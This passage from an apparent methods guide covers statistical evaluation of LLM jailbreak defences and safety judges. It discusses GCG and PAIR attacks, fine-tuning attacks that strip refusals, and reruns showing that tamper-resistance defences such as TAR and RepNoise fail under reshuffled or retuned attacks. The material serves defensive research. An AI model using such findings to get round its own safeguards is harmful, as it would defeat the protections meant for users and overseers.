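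Such mistakes are common in claims that a defence has no drawbacks. In *Safety Game*, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026) present a method that tries to choose the most helpful of several candidate answers while keeping estimated risk within a limit. They tested it against six other selection rules on five models. On a safety benchmark of 11,435 questions, most comparisons favoured their method with p < 0.0001. On a set of 221 questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, most differences were not significant. They read the smaller benchmarks as evidence that the method improves safety "without degrading helpfulness".

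One of the non-significant results on the 221 questions compared the new method, on Llama-2-13B, with a rule that picks the answer the model judges most likely to be correct. The new method alone was right on 23 questions, and the rule alone was right on 38 (p = 0.07). That is a loss of 6.8 points for the new method, with a 95% interval from a loss of 13.7 points to a gain of 0.1. (The loss is 5.9 points when calculated from the published accuracies.) This result is much better evidence of a loss than of no change.

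The size of the test set determines how much a null result can show. On the small benchmark, another comparison for the same model split 41 to 42, with a p-value of 1.0 and a 90% interval from −7.2 to 6.3 points. On the large benchmark, a comparison for Llama-3.2-1B split 2,274 to 2,291, with a p-value of 0.81 and a 90% interval from −1.1 to 0.8 points. The large-benchmark result is far stronger evidence that the two methods perform equally well, even though its p-value is lower.

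### Testing a claim of no cost

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The test assumes that the true difference is at least this large, in either direction, and rejects that assumption if the whole 90% interval lies between −margin and +margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

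A defence's effect on helpfulness is usually a concern only if the model becomes less helpful. A non-inferiority test therefore checks only that the loss is smaller than the margin.

Suppose defences A and B also face 200 harmless prompts, of which B alone refuses 9 and A alone refuses 5 (again, invented numbers). B's refusal rate is 2 percentage points higher, and the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.42. The standard error is 1.87 points, so the one-sided 95% upper limit for the increase is 2 + 1.645 × 1.87, or 5.1 points. If the evaluator had set a margin of 3 points, B would fail the non-inferiority test because the upper limit exceeds that margin. The evaluator could not conclude from these data that B refuses more often, or that any increase is acceptably small.

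For a margin m, and assuming that the defences really are equal, 80% power requires about

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × ψ / m²

With the 7% discordant share in this example, a 3-point margin requires about 481 harmless prompts and a 1-point margin about 4,330. Claims that a defence barely worsens results on harmless prompts therefore need larger test sets than most claims that it works.

The margin should be based on the intended use. For a service that handles a million harmless requests a day, a 1-point margin permits 10,000 extra refusals a day. The evaluator has to set the margin before seeing the results, because almost any defence can pass if the margin is wide enough.

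With a 5-point margin, chosen here only for illustration, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's published counts for the 221 questions establish non-inferiority in 21 of 30 comparisons. The most relevant baseline is probably the answer the model itself rates most likely, since that is closest to using no extra method. Safety Game is non-inferior to this baseline on four of the five models, but it is 11 points worse on the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B (p = 0.0097). The claim of no loss is therefore reasonable for most of the models, but not all.

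Correcting for multiple tests would have hidden that loss. With 30 comparisons the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0017, so the 11-point drop would count as non-significant. A correction makes it harder to declare a difference, which guards against false claims of improvement but makes it easier to claim that nothing got worse. An evaluator who claims that a defence is non-inferior on every model has to show that it passes a non-inferiority test on each one at the 5% level, but does not need to correct further for multiple tests.

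To test for over-refusal, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh used 100 ordinary or borderline requests and counted standard refusals. Their method refused 3 requests, and two simpler rules refused none. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.25, but the one-sided upper limit for the method's refusal rate is 7.6%, so it would fail a test with a 5-point margin.

SkillShield's instructions based on known attacks did better with more data. Across 731 harmless programming tasks, they led to at most 5 refusals on safety grounds (0.68%) on any of the six models, and the rival defences led to none. Wu and colleagues gave no p-value because they considered a paired test uninformative when the rivals' rates were all zero. A non-inferiority test is still informative. The upper limit for 5 refusals in 731 tasks is about 1.4%, so the defence would pass with a 2-point margin. Instructions based on the agent's past failures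 were less reliable, and one set made Qwen3-Coder-Next refuse 16.3% of the tasks. The study did not measure whether agents with these instructions still completed their work, so its results support a claim about refusals but not about general usefulness.

### Significant but trivial

Very large test sets create the opposite problem, because even small differences can be statistically significant. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers that screen prompts for jailbreaks, using 5,924 test prompts. They included a support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that here relied mainly on counts of words and word pairs, and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. LightGBM was right and the SVM wrong on 94 prompts, while the SVM was right and LightGBM wrong on 54, which gives a p-value of 0.0013. Five such classifiers make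 ten pairs, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005, and the difference is still significant.

The difference is only 0.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 1.1. LightGBM takes 49 milliseconds per prompt, while the SVM takes 3, and it costs an estimated $2.77 per million prompts instead of $0.17. Some companies would pay that for slightly better screening, but the p-value doesn't measure whether the improvement is worth the extra time and money. Changing the source of the attacks had a much larger effect. When the team trained both classifiers on four collections of prompts and tested them on five others, the SVM caught 27% of attacks and LightGBM caught 26%.

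A single average can also hide large differences that cancel out. On the prompts from the five new collections, Majhi and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between Mamba-130M, a small neural network, and Meta's PromptGuard (p = 0.076). Mamba alone was right on 59 of 3,296 prompts and PromptGuard alone on 81. The 90% interval for the gap runs from 0.1 to 1.3 points in PromptGuard's favour, so the two would pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin. But only 100 of the prompts were harmless. PromptGuard flagged all 100 as attacks, while Mamba allowed 58. Majhi and colleagues rightly conclude that the two are not interchangeable. Evaluators should test harmful and harmless prompts separately, with a margin for each.

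An effect size with an interval gives readers most of what they need to judge whether a difference matters. For success rates, the plainest effect size is the difference in percentage points. Young also uses Cohen's h, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

The usual benchmarks for h are 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one. Qwen3Guard's drop in accuracy from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones has an h of about 1.3, while its lead over WildGuard has an h of only 0.07. But these benchmarks are a poor guide to harm. The fall from 30% to 22% between A and B has an h of 0.18, and a fall from 2% to 0.2% has an h of 0.19. Both are close to the benchmark for a small effect, but the second removes nine in ten successful attacks. Reporting both rates with the difference and its interval is more useful.

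## Checking whether the result depends on settings

So far A and B have been compared using only one temperature, one system prompt and one training run each. B's lead might depend on that combination, and adding more test prompts would not reveal this. A settings check repeats the comparison under other reasonable combinations to see whether the lead holds.

Even details that papers rarely report can change an attack's success rate. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of GCG, an automated search for a string of characters to append to a request, against Llama 3.1 8B on 100 HarmBench behaviours. The tests varied details such as the chat template (the markers that separate the user's words from the model's), the filter that removes unusable characters, and the numerical precision of the model's weights. With a system prompt in place,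 the attack succeeded on between 71% and 85% of the behaviours across five reasonable versions of the setup. Removing the system prompt lowered the success rate to 47%.

Some of that 14-point range may be due to chance in the search. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's repeated runs, two identical searches disagreed on roughly 15 of 100 behaviours. If GCG varies as much, five identical runs would typically span about 6 points, so the details probably made a difference too. A team that tested B itself and copied A's success rate from another paper could find an 8-point gap between them caused only by differences in software.

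### Fix, match, vary or average

How to handle a setting depends largely on who controls it in real use. The company that runs the model chooses the temperature, and an attacker chooses how long to search and how often to restart. Nobody chooses a random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, for its effect on safety.

| Setting | What to do |
|---|---|
| Temperature | Fix at the value used in deployment; vary if users can change it |
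| Sampling seed | Average over several outputs per prompt |
| System prompt | Fix at the deployed text, the same for A and B unless it is the defence; vary the wording as a check |
| Output length | Match, preferably by letting the model finish its answer |
| Attack steps and queries | Match, then vary to see whether the ranking changes |
| Attack restarts | Match the number; average for a typical attacker, take the best for a persistent one |
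| Filter threshold | Match on over-refusal, or vary to get the whole curve |
| Defence strength and learning rate | Choose on separate data, then fix; vary around the chosen value as a check |
| Training seed | Average over several training runs |

Beyer and colleagues, like Miller, advise against testing at temperature zero just because it is convenient. A model that looks robust at that setting may still produce harmful answers under ordinary sampling.

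Restarts and training seeds both involve chance, but they should be treated differently. An attacker can restart a search ten times and keep the best result, but a user of defence B gets whichever trained model the developer released.

### How often a model changes its answer

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much temperature and sampling seed affect refusals. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five seeds, giving 70,080 answers in all. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

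Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 answers. The next table breaks the results down by temperature, and its second column gives the range across the four models. The last two columns, for Llama 3.1 8B only, show how often the label from one answer, or the majority label from three, matched the majority label from all five.

| Temperature | Requests that changed label (%) | One answer matches (%) | Three answers match (%) |
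|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9–12.0 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| 0.3 | 9.9–17.6 | 95.1 | 97.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3–20.1 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| 1.0 | 12.6–23.6 | 90.3 | 94.8 |

Larsen recommends one sample per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more than three at higher ones and ten when pooling across temperatures. Agreement exceeded 97% at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 only with all five samples.

A model's answers can change between runs even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token. Small rounding differences on the graphics processors can change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges. Llama gave exactly the same text under all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, while Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 requests, but the judge still gave mixed labels on 9 of them. At least 9 of that model's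 81 label changes at temperature zero therefore came from the judge.

The share of requests whose label changed across the 20 answers also depended on the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 32% with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 27.3% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. How partial help is counted has a larger effect. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests changed label, but this falls to 17.8% if partial help counts as compliance and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal.

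The recommended numbers of samples are for labelling a single request reliably, not for comparing A and B. They are also somewhat too low, because the five-answer majority includes the answers being tested. An attack success rate averages over many prompts, so much of the noise in individual labels cancels. Suppose that 40 of the 200 invented prompts each have a 50% chance of success under each defence. A rerun would then shift each defence's rate by about 1.6 points (√(40 × 0.25)/200), and the gap between them by about 2.2 points. That is too little to explain an 8-point lead, but enough to make a 3-point lead uncertain. Jailbreak prompts may also be less stable than the plain requests in this study.

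### Comparing filters at the same over-refusal rate

A filter usually gives each prompt or output a harm score and blocks everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. The filter therefore has a curve of attack success rates, one for each level of over-refusal, and a published attack success rate is one point on that curve.

Suppose that A and B are both filters, and that at their default thresholds A blocks 6% of harmless prompts and B blocks 8%. Moving the thresholds gives these invented results:

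| Harmless prompts blocked (%) | A's attack success rate (%) | B's attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41 | 47 |
| 4 | 35 | 36 |
| 6 | 30 | 28 |
| 8 | 24 | 22 |
| 12 | 19 | 13 |

At the default thresholds, B leads by 8 points (30% against 22%). When both filters block the same share of harmless prompts, either 6% or 8%, B leads by only 2 points. Most of the original gap therefore came from B's stricter threshold. The ranking also reverses at low over-refusal rates, so A is the better choice for a service that can tolerate only 2% over-refusal.

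To match two filters, the evaluator runs both on a separate set of harmless prompts, sorts each filter's scores, and sets its threshold so that the chosen share of prompts lies above it. This requires many harmless prompts. If a filter blocks 12 of 200, the 95% Wilson interval for its true rate runs from 3.5% to 10.2%. Near A's default, each extra point of over-refusal lowers the attack success rate by about 3 points, so a small mismatch could hide or create a 2-point lead. With 2,000 harmless prompts at the same block rate, the interval narrows to about 5.0% to 7.1%. Beyer and colleagues point out that harmless prompts take little compute to run, because each needs only one output and no search for an attack.

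The area under the curve summarises all thresholds in one number, but it gives weight to thresholds no company would use, such as those that block half of all harmless requests. Limiting the area to over-refusal below, say, 10% avoids this. Safety training has no threshold, so each trained model gives a single point. The evaluator can compare it with a filter by setting the filter's threshold so that both have the same over-refusal rate. Training at several strengths would produce a curve, but each point would require a separate training run.

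Readers often cannot make such comparisons themselves, because many defence papers leave out over-refusal results, as Beyer and colleagues found.

### Repeating the training

Two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ considerably in safety if they use different random seeds, which determine, for instance, the order of the training examples. Suppose B is a kind of safety training, and its developers repeat it with five seeds, test the five models on the same 200 prompts, and find attack success rates of 14, 19, 22, 27 and 33%.

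The mean is 23% and the standard deviation is 7.3 points, so the standard error of the mean is 7.3/√5, or 3.3 points. With five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from about 14% to 32%, which includes A's 30%. If the developers had trained only once, they might have reported a 16-point lead over A or a 3-point deficit. Testing one of the five models on ten thousand prompts would measure that model precisely but would not narrow the interval for the method.

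Which interval matters depends on the claim. A company deciding whether to deploy a particular trained model can test that model and ignore the other seeds. A paper that recommends a training method needs several seeds, because its claim covers training runs that other people will carry out. If developers train five models and release the safest, they should measure it again on new prompts, because the best of five results is partly luck.

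The spread in the invented example is larger than in some real cases, but not unrealistically large. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models further on ordinary, harmless instructions, which is known to weaken refusals. They repeated each set-up with five seeds and sent 440 harmful requests to every model. In the most extreme case, one version of Llama 3.2 1B complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%, although only the seed differed. A test that treated these as two separate samples would give a p-value of about 0.001. These were the lowest and highest of five runs, and randomness in the outputs also contributed to the gap, but the example shows how easily a single run per method could produce a "significant" difference between identical methods.

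The seed also affected the conclusion about temperature. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no visible effect on the Mistral models. However, the ranges over the five seeds overlapped so much that researchers who tested only one Llama model might have concluded the opposite.

Results can also vary with the base model's original training, before any safety training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied 150 models with a billion parameters each. They trained three base models with different seeds on each of 25 datasets, then did two separate safety-training runs, also with different seeds, on each base model. The choice of dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often a model broke, the base model's training run for 32%, and the safety-training seed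 for 19%. These shares are rough because there were only 25 datasets, and the interval for the base model's share is 16% to 59%.

The training run mattered even more for which jailbreaks worked. Success rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.984 between models that shared a base model, and 0.811 between models that shared only the training data. The most effective of 91 attack templates stayed the most effective in 67% of pairs that differed only in the safety-training seed, but in 27% of pairs with different base models. An evaluator who picks the strongest templates against one model and then compares A and B on another may therefore be using a weak attack. Testing both defences on two or three base models is a useful check, although all the models in this study were small.

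### Reruns of published defences

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further on harmful examples to remove its refusals. Some defences aim to make this harder. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran evaluations of such defences in an influential paper, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

Qi and colleagues first tested RepNoise, a defence that tries to turn the model's internal representations of harmful material into noise. Its developers had fed the attacker's training examples to the model in a fixed order, so the attack involved no randomness. Qi and colleagues used the same code and settings but shuffled the examples, and ran each attack five times. The original result fell within the range of their results. But at two of the three learning rates (which set the size of each training step), the most successful of the five runs made the defended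 model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduces the second defence, TAR, which aims to remove knowledge useful for weapons and keep it from coming back. Before an attack, the defended model scored about 25% on a multiple-choice biology test, no better than guessing. In the original results, two of three attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. With five seeds, the best run of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. The developers of TAR later confirmed that results vary with the order of the data.

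Averaging can hide such failures. The main result for TAR was a mean over 28 attack configurations, 20 of which used the same kind of training on the same dataset with different settings. An attacker needs only one configuration that works, so a defence that stops 27 of them and fails against the other is still broken, even though its mean looks excellent. Evaluators should average over the defence's training seeds but report the worst case over settings that the attacker can choose.

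The result also depended on how the test was worded and scored. Adding the model's usual chat template and reading its full answers, instead of only the first token, raised the score of an early version of TAR from about 25% to over 45% without any attack. A later version did not have this weakness but was overly cautious about harmless biology questions.

The ranking of two defences can change with the training settings used to attack them. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) introduces BECON, a newer defence that tries to slow down harmful training by flattening the path the training would follow. The team attacked BECON and RepNoise with different learning rates and numbers of epochs, or passes through the harmful data, then counted harmful answers to 699 questions. RepNoise did better than BECON in 4 of the 11 distinct configurations. The team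 reran two of those four with two more seeds. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

| Attack | Defence | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

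RepNoise's lead in both configurations came entirely from the first seed. BECON's mean at 20 epochs is 6.8 points lower, but the standard error of that difference is 8.6 points, so the data do not establish that BECON is better either. BECON's results clearly vary less. The choice of reruns was also one-sided, since the team repeated two configurations in which its own method had lost and none in which it had won. RepNoise's narrower leads at 50 epochs and at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ are still based on one seed.

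Whether BECON beat another defence, Booster, depended on which setting the team varied. Booster allowed fewer harmful answers in five of six tests with different numbers of epochs, while BECON allowed fewer in five of six tests with different learning rates. The gaps in the epoch tests were at most 3.2 points, again with one seed, so it would be safer to call the two roughly equal than to rank them.

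Large differences between defences are more likely to persist when a setting such as the random seed changes. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other. They trained two defences with three seeds each and found a gap of 12.83 points between them. The standard deviations between seeds were 1.55 and 0.70 points, which gives the gap a standard error of about 1 point, so seed variation could hardly account for the gap. They describe smaller gaps in their results as seed noise.

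### Designing a settings check

Changing one setting at a time requires the fewest runs. The evaluator starts from a default combination, changes one setting, and restores it before changing the next. Six settings with three values each need 13 runs, one for the default combination and two for each setting's alternatives. With 200 prompts and two defences, that is 5,200 outputs.

This design misses interactions, in which the effect of one setting depends on another. Suppose that a check of A and B covers temperature and the system prompt, with these invented results:

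| | With system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | B leads by 8 points | B leads by 4 points |
| Temperature 1.0 | B leads by 5 points | A leads by 6 points |

Starting from the top left, the evaluator would check the cells to the right and below, find B ahead in both, and miss the reversal. The BECON tests have the same gap because they vary the number of epochs and the learning rate separately, and so never combine a high learning rate with many epochs.

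A full grid tests every combination and finds interactions between settings, but six settings with three values each make 729 combinations and 291,600 outputs. Grids are practical for two or three settings, as in Larsen's study or the replication with 49 decoding configurations. They also don't test values between the chosen ones.

Random search tests randomly chosen combinations of settings, as many as the budget allows. Sixty draws have a 95% chance of including at least one of the worst 5% of combinations (1 − 0.95^60), but about an 8% chance of including any particular one of the 729. Random search is therefore much better at finding weaknesses that span many combinations than isolated ones.

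Evaluators can also list every reasonable specification, including analysis choices such as whether partial help counts as harmful, and publish the gap between A and B under each. Readers can then see whether the headline figure is typical. Many specifications take little extra work, because evaluators can apply another threshold or counting rule to stored outputs and filter scores. However, the share of specifications that favour B is not the probability that B is better. Near-duplicates can dominate the list, as they did among the 28 attacks on TAR, and a few unrealistic specifications can make a sound result look fragile.

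For A and B, a reasonable plan would be to change each setting once, run a small grid on the two settings that matter most, and repeat the training with at least five seeds. Some variation in the gap will be due to chance, so B's lead could be significant at one temperature and not at another even if temperature doesn't affect the gap. To test whether temperature matters, the evaluator should calculate how much the difference between A and B changes on each prompt when the temperature changes, then report the average change with an interval clustered by behaviour.

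### Choosing settings on separate data

Developers usually choose a threshold, a training strength and a learning rate by trying several settings and keeping the best. If they do this on the test prompts, the result is biased. Suppose 20 versions of B all have a true attack success rate of 30%, and their measured rates vary independently with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The lowest measured rate will on average be about 24%, so developers who reported it would show a 6-point improvement that does not exist. In practice, the 20 versions would face the same prompts and their results would vary together, which makes the bias smaller but does not remove it.

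Developers can avoid tuning on the test set by choosing settings on one set of behaviours and measuring the final rate on another. HarmBench sets aside 100 behaviours for tuning for this reason. All wordings of a request have to go in the same set, because developers who tune on three wordings and test on two others have in effect tuned on the test set. Beyer and colleagues propose that every new benchmark come with a small development set for quick experiments, and that headline claims use the full set. They acknowledge that reviewers may come to accept the development results as sufficient.

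Overlap can also enter through training data. Nguyen, Le and colleagues found that datasets commonly used for this kind of defence shared examples between the safety training, the attack and the final test, a problem Qi and colleagues had already pointed out. Nguyen and Le's team instead built three separate sets, with 4,972 examples for the defence, 4,986 for the attack and 699 test questions.

Using separate prompts for development and testing is not enough if the attack is the same. R2D2, a defence trained against GCG, also holds up fairly well against other attacks that push the model towards a fixed opening phrase, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request. Keeping at least one type of attack out of development gives a better idea of how a defence handles new attacks.

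Baselines need to be tuned as carefully as the new method. If B's developers try 20 settings for B but run A with its defaults, part of B's lead comes from the extra tuning. A fair procedure gives both defences the same number of trials on the same development set and uses the same rule to choose settings, such as the lowest attack success rate with no more than 6% over-refusal. Defaults can also handicap a team's own method. Nguyen, Le and colleagues found that Booster did better than their method, BECON, on some measures on a dataset of maths problems. They suspect this is because they used one default configuration for every dataset. Testing that explanation would require tuning both methods on the maths dataset.

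Attacks need tuning for the same reason. Qi and colleagues noticed that TAR made the first steps of an attacker's training unstable, so they increased the step size gradually over 100 steps instead of 30, and reduced it slowly afterwards. The attack then succeeded consistently. If an evaluator tunes an attack against defence A but uses the default version against defence B, B will look safer than it is.

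## Choosing a judge and checking it against people

The rates of 30% and 22% for defences A and B are calculated from a judge's verdicts. Evaluators therefore need to choose a judge that measures the kind of harm they care about and check its verdicts against human labels.

### How judges reach a verdict

The simplest judge is a program that searches each output for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nearly 90 jailbreak papers from 2023 and 2024 and found that this was the second most common method, with 23.1% of uses. This method counts nonsense as a success and can miss real harm. The list of 37 phrases tested in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) includes "never" and "is not", so harmful instructions containing either phrase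 count as a refusal.

A trained classifier is a model that developers have trained further on labelled examples. To build HarmBench's classifier, Mazeika and colleagues first adjusted prompts for GPT-4 until its verdicts agreed closely with human labels. They then trained a Llama 2 model over 15 rounds. In each round, GPT-4 and the Llama model judged 10,000 to 15,000 outputs, and the team retrained the Llama model on all the cases where the two had disagreed so far.

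Llama Guard is a classifier that reads a conversation and a list of banned categories. It first outputs "safe" or "unsafe", then lists any categories the text violates (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*). The probability of the first word serves as a score, so evaluators can set their own threshold. They can also rewrite the categories without retraining the model.

A prompted judge is a general chat model with instructions to grade outputs. It takes minutes to set up, but its verdicts depend on the wording of the instructions.

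A scored rubric splits the grading into parts. In the rubric from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, a model decides whether the output is a refusal (1 or 0) and rates how specific and how convincing it is. Both ratings run from 1 to 5 and are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

If an output doesn't refuse and gets 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness on the rubric, its score is (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or 0.625. Souly and colleagues compared several judges with the median rating of five people on 1,361 outputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, refusal-phrase matching overstated success by 0.48 on average, and the rubric by 0.01.

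### A checklist for each request

The same rubric applies to every request, so the judge has to infer what a harmful answer would contain. In *GuidedBench*, presented at ICLR in 2026, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025; a different team from Yangsibo Huang's) instead wrote a separate checklist for each of 200 harmful questions. They chose the questions from 1,823 in six existing test sets and rewrote most of the ones they chose. Each checklist has an average of 4.3 points, which are things a useful answer would have to mention or steps it would have to explain. The judge looks for each point in the output, and the score is the share of points it finds.

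With this method, the most successful of ten attacks scored about 30% on average, although earlier papers had reported success rates above 90% for some of them. The new score measures the share of the available points an attack obtains, so an attack that gets a third of the points on every question scores 33%, even if a yes-or-no judge would count every answer as a success. The questions were also new, so mistakes by earlier judges explain only part of the drop.

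A test on failed attacks, such as outputs that merely rephrase the request, gives more direct evidence about mistakes. The team ran each judging method on the same general language model, DeepSeek-V3, so this did not test HarmBench's own trained classifier. HarmBench's method wrongly counted 64% of these rephrasings as successes, the StrongREJECT rubric 17% and the checklists 5%. But another language model had picked out the failed attacks, and a few did contain some harmful information.

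The checklists also made different judge models agree more closely. The variance between three models' scores was 0.008, compared with 0.043 to 0.045 for three other judging methods that use language models. Some of this reduction comes from averaging over checklist points. If the models disagreed about each point as often as they otherwise do about a whole answer, and their disagreements were independent across points, averaging about four points would cut the variance by roughly three quarters. Close agreement also doesn't show that the scores are right, since every judge will miss harmful content that is not on the checklist.

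### Compliance, usefulness and policy violation

These judges differ in what they count as harmful. HarmBench's classifier measures compliance, so it counts clear attempts to comply even if they fail. Under its written criteria, harmful content still counts if it comes with a warning, but merely discussing the request does not. If the request is for code, the response must contain actual code to count. StrongREJECT and GuidedBench measure usefulness to an attacker, so a failed attempt may score poorly.

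Llama Guard detects policy violations, which can occur in text that does not carry out the request. Wan and colleagues describe a model that answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 flagged the story for violence, while HarmBench's classifier treated it as parody. OpenAI's moderation service, which checks only the output, flagged dozens of answers that a human labeller considered harmless, mostly refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The service also has no category for misinformation, so it missed many answers to requests for fake news.

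Judges tend to do best in tests based on their own definition. HarmBench's classifier agreed with people more often than any rival when the people applied HarmBench's criteria, and StrongREJECT's rubric had the smallest average error when people rated usefulness. These results therefore help only a little in choosing between definitions. Compliance suits a study of whether safeguards hold, usefulness suits a study of real-world misuse, and policy violation suits a company worried about its product's output. Many researchers never make this choice explicitly. Of 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 5 developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

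### Building a calibration set

To measure a judge's errors, the evaluator needs a calibration set, which consists of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Write the criteria, try them on a pilot sample and then fix them.
2. Sample outputs from every combination of defence and attack.
3. Include outputs that the judge passed as well as those it flagged.
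4. Have at least two people label each output independently, without seeing the defence or the judge's verdict.
5. Calculate the judge's error rates, with intervals.

The second step is necessary because a judge's error rate varies from one set of outputs to another. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the harmful outputs in Wan's study but only 59% in Wei, Shang and Bai (2026), *Evolving Security in LLMs*. The two studies used different attacks, criteria and labellers, so a published error rate is a poor substitute for a fresh check.

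A judge's errors can also be uneven within a study. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two raters labelled 300 outputs in different orders, seeing only the request and the response. Of the 97 outputs with a stored judge verdict, the judge wrongly counted five as successful attacks and missed none. The paper concludes that its results for defences are conservative. That holds for each attack success rate, but not necessarily for the difference between two rates. If the judge overcounts mainly on the undefended model, the defence looks more effective than it is.

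The third step needs some care with the arithmetic. Suppose the evaluator labels 40 of the 44 outputs that the judge flagged for defence B and 40 of the 156 that it passed. People find 32 harmful outputs in the flagged group and 4 in the passed group (invented numbers). The judge appears to have caught 32 of 36 harmful outputs, or 89%. But each labelled output in the passed group stands for about four outputs, so the totals need scaling up:

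- flagged and harmful: 44 × 32/40 = 35.2
- passed but harmful: 156 × 4/40 = 15.6

The estimated true positive rate is 35.2/(35.2 + 15.6), or 69%. The 95% Wilson interval for 4 out of 40 is 4% to 23%, so the true positive rate could be from about 50% to 85%. Labelling more of the passed outputs would narrow this range most.

### Accuracy when harm is rare

Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on 1,040 outputs, of which the human labeller marked only 48 as harmful. The next table covers five of the judges and adds an imaginary one that never flags anything. The rates, but not kappa, are calculated from the published counts.

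| Judge | Harmful outputs missed | False alarms | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 48 | 0 | 95.4 | – | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 92.3 | 22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 96.7 | 60 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 97.4 | 82 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 97.8 | 69 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
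| GPT-4o with written criteria | 9 | 8 | 98.4 | 83 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Accuracy mostly reflects how a judge performs on the 992 harmless outputs, so it hides large differences in how much harm each judge finds. A judge that flagged nothing would be right 95.4% of the time, more often than OpenAI's service. HarmBench's classifier has higher accuracy than refusal-phrase matching, but it missed three times as many harmful outputs.

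Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, depends on how common harmful outputs are. Llama Guard's precision is 69% here, but it would be 98% if half the outputs were harmful and its true and false positive rates stayed the same.

Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

GPT-4o and the human labeller agreed on 98.4% of outputs. Two labellers who flagged outputs at random, at the same rates as these two, would agree on 91.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.984 − 0.913)/(1 − 0.913), or about 0.81. Kappa also depends on how common harm is. In *Membrane* (2026), three people checked 100 requests meant to be harmless, and nobody saw harm in 97 of them. Yet kappa was close to zero, because nearly all the ratings were the same and chance agreement was almost perfect.

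Youden's J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, and neither rate depends directly on how common harm is. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing judges because of a simple relationship. If x is the true rate of harm, the judge is expected to report

y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When the judge has the same error rates on both defences, the measured gap is therefore J times the true gap. A judge with a J of 0.8 would show a true gap of 10 points as 8.

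But J does not account for the noise that false alarms add, which matters when harm is rare. In an invented example, the true success rates are 5% and 2%, one judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, and another has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 1%. The first judge has the higher J, at 0.80 against 0.69, yet detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 3,000 separate prompts per defence with the first judge and 1,200 with the second. Evaluators should report both error rates and give extra weight to a low false positive rate when comparing strong defences.

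### How many harmful outputs to label

The true positive rate depends only on harmful outputs, so these limit its precision. To estimate it to within a margin m with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs about

n = 1.96² × TPR × (1 − TPR) / m²

harmful outputs:

| Expected true positive rate | Within 10 points | Within 5 points |
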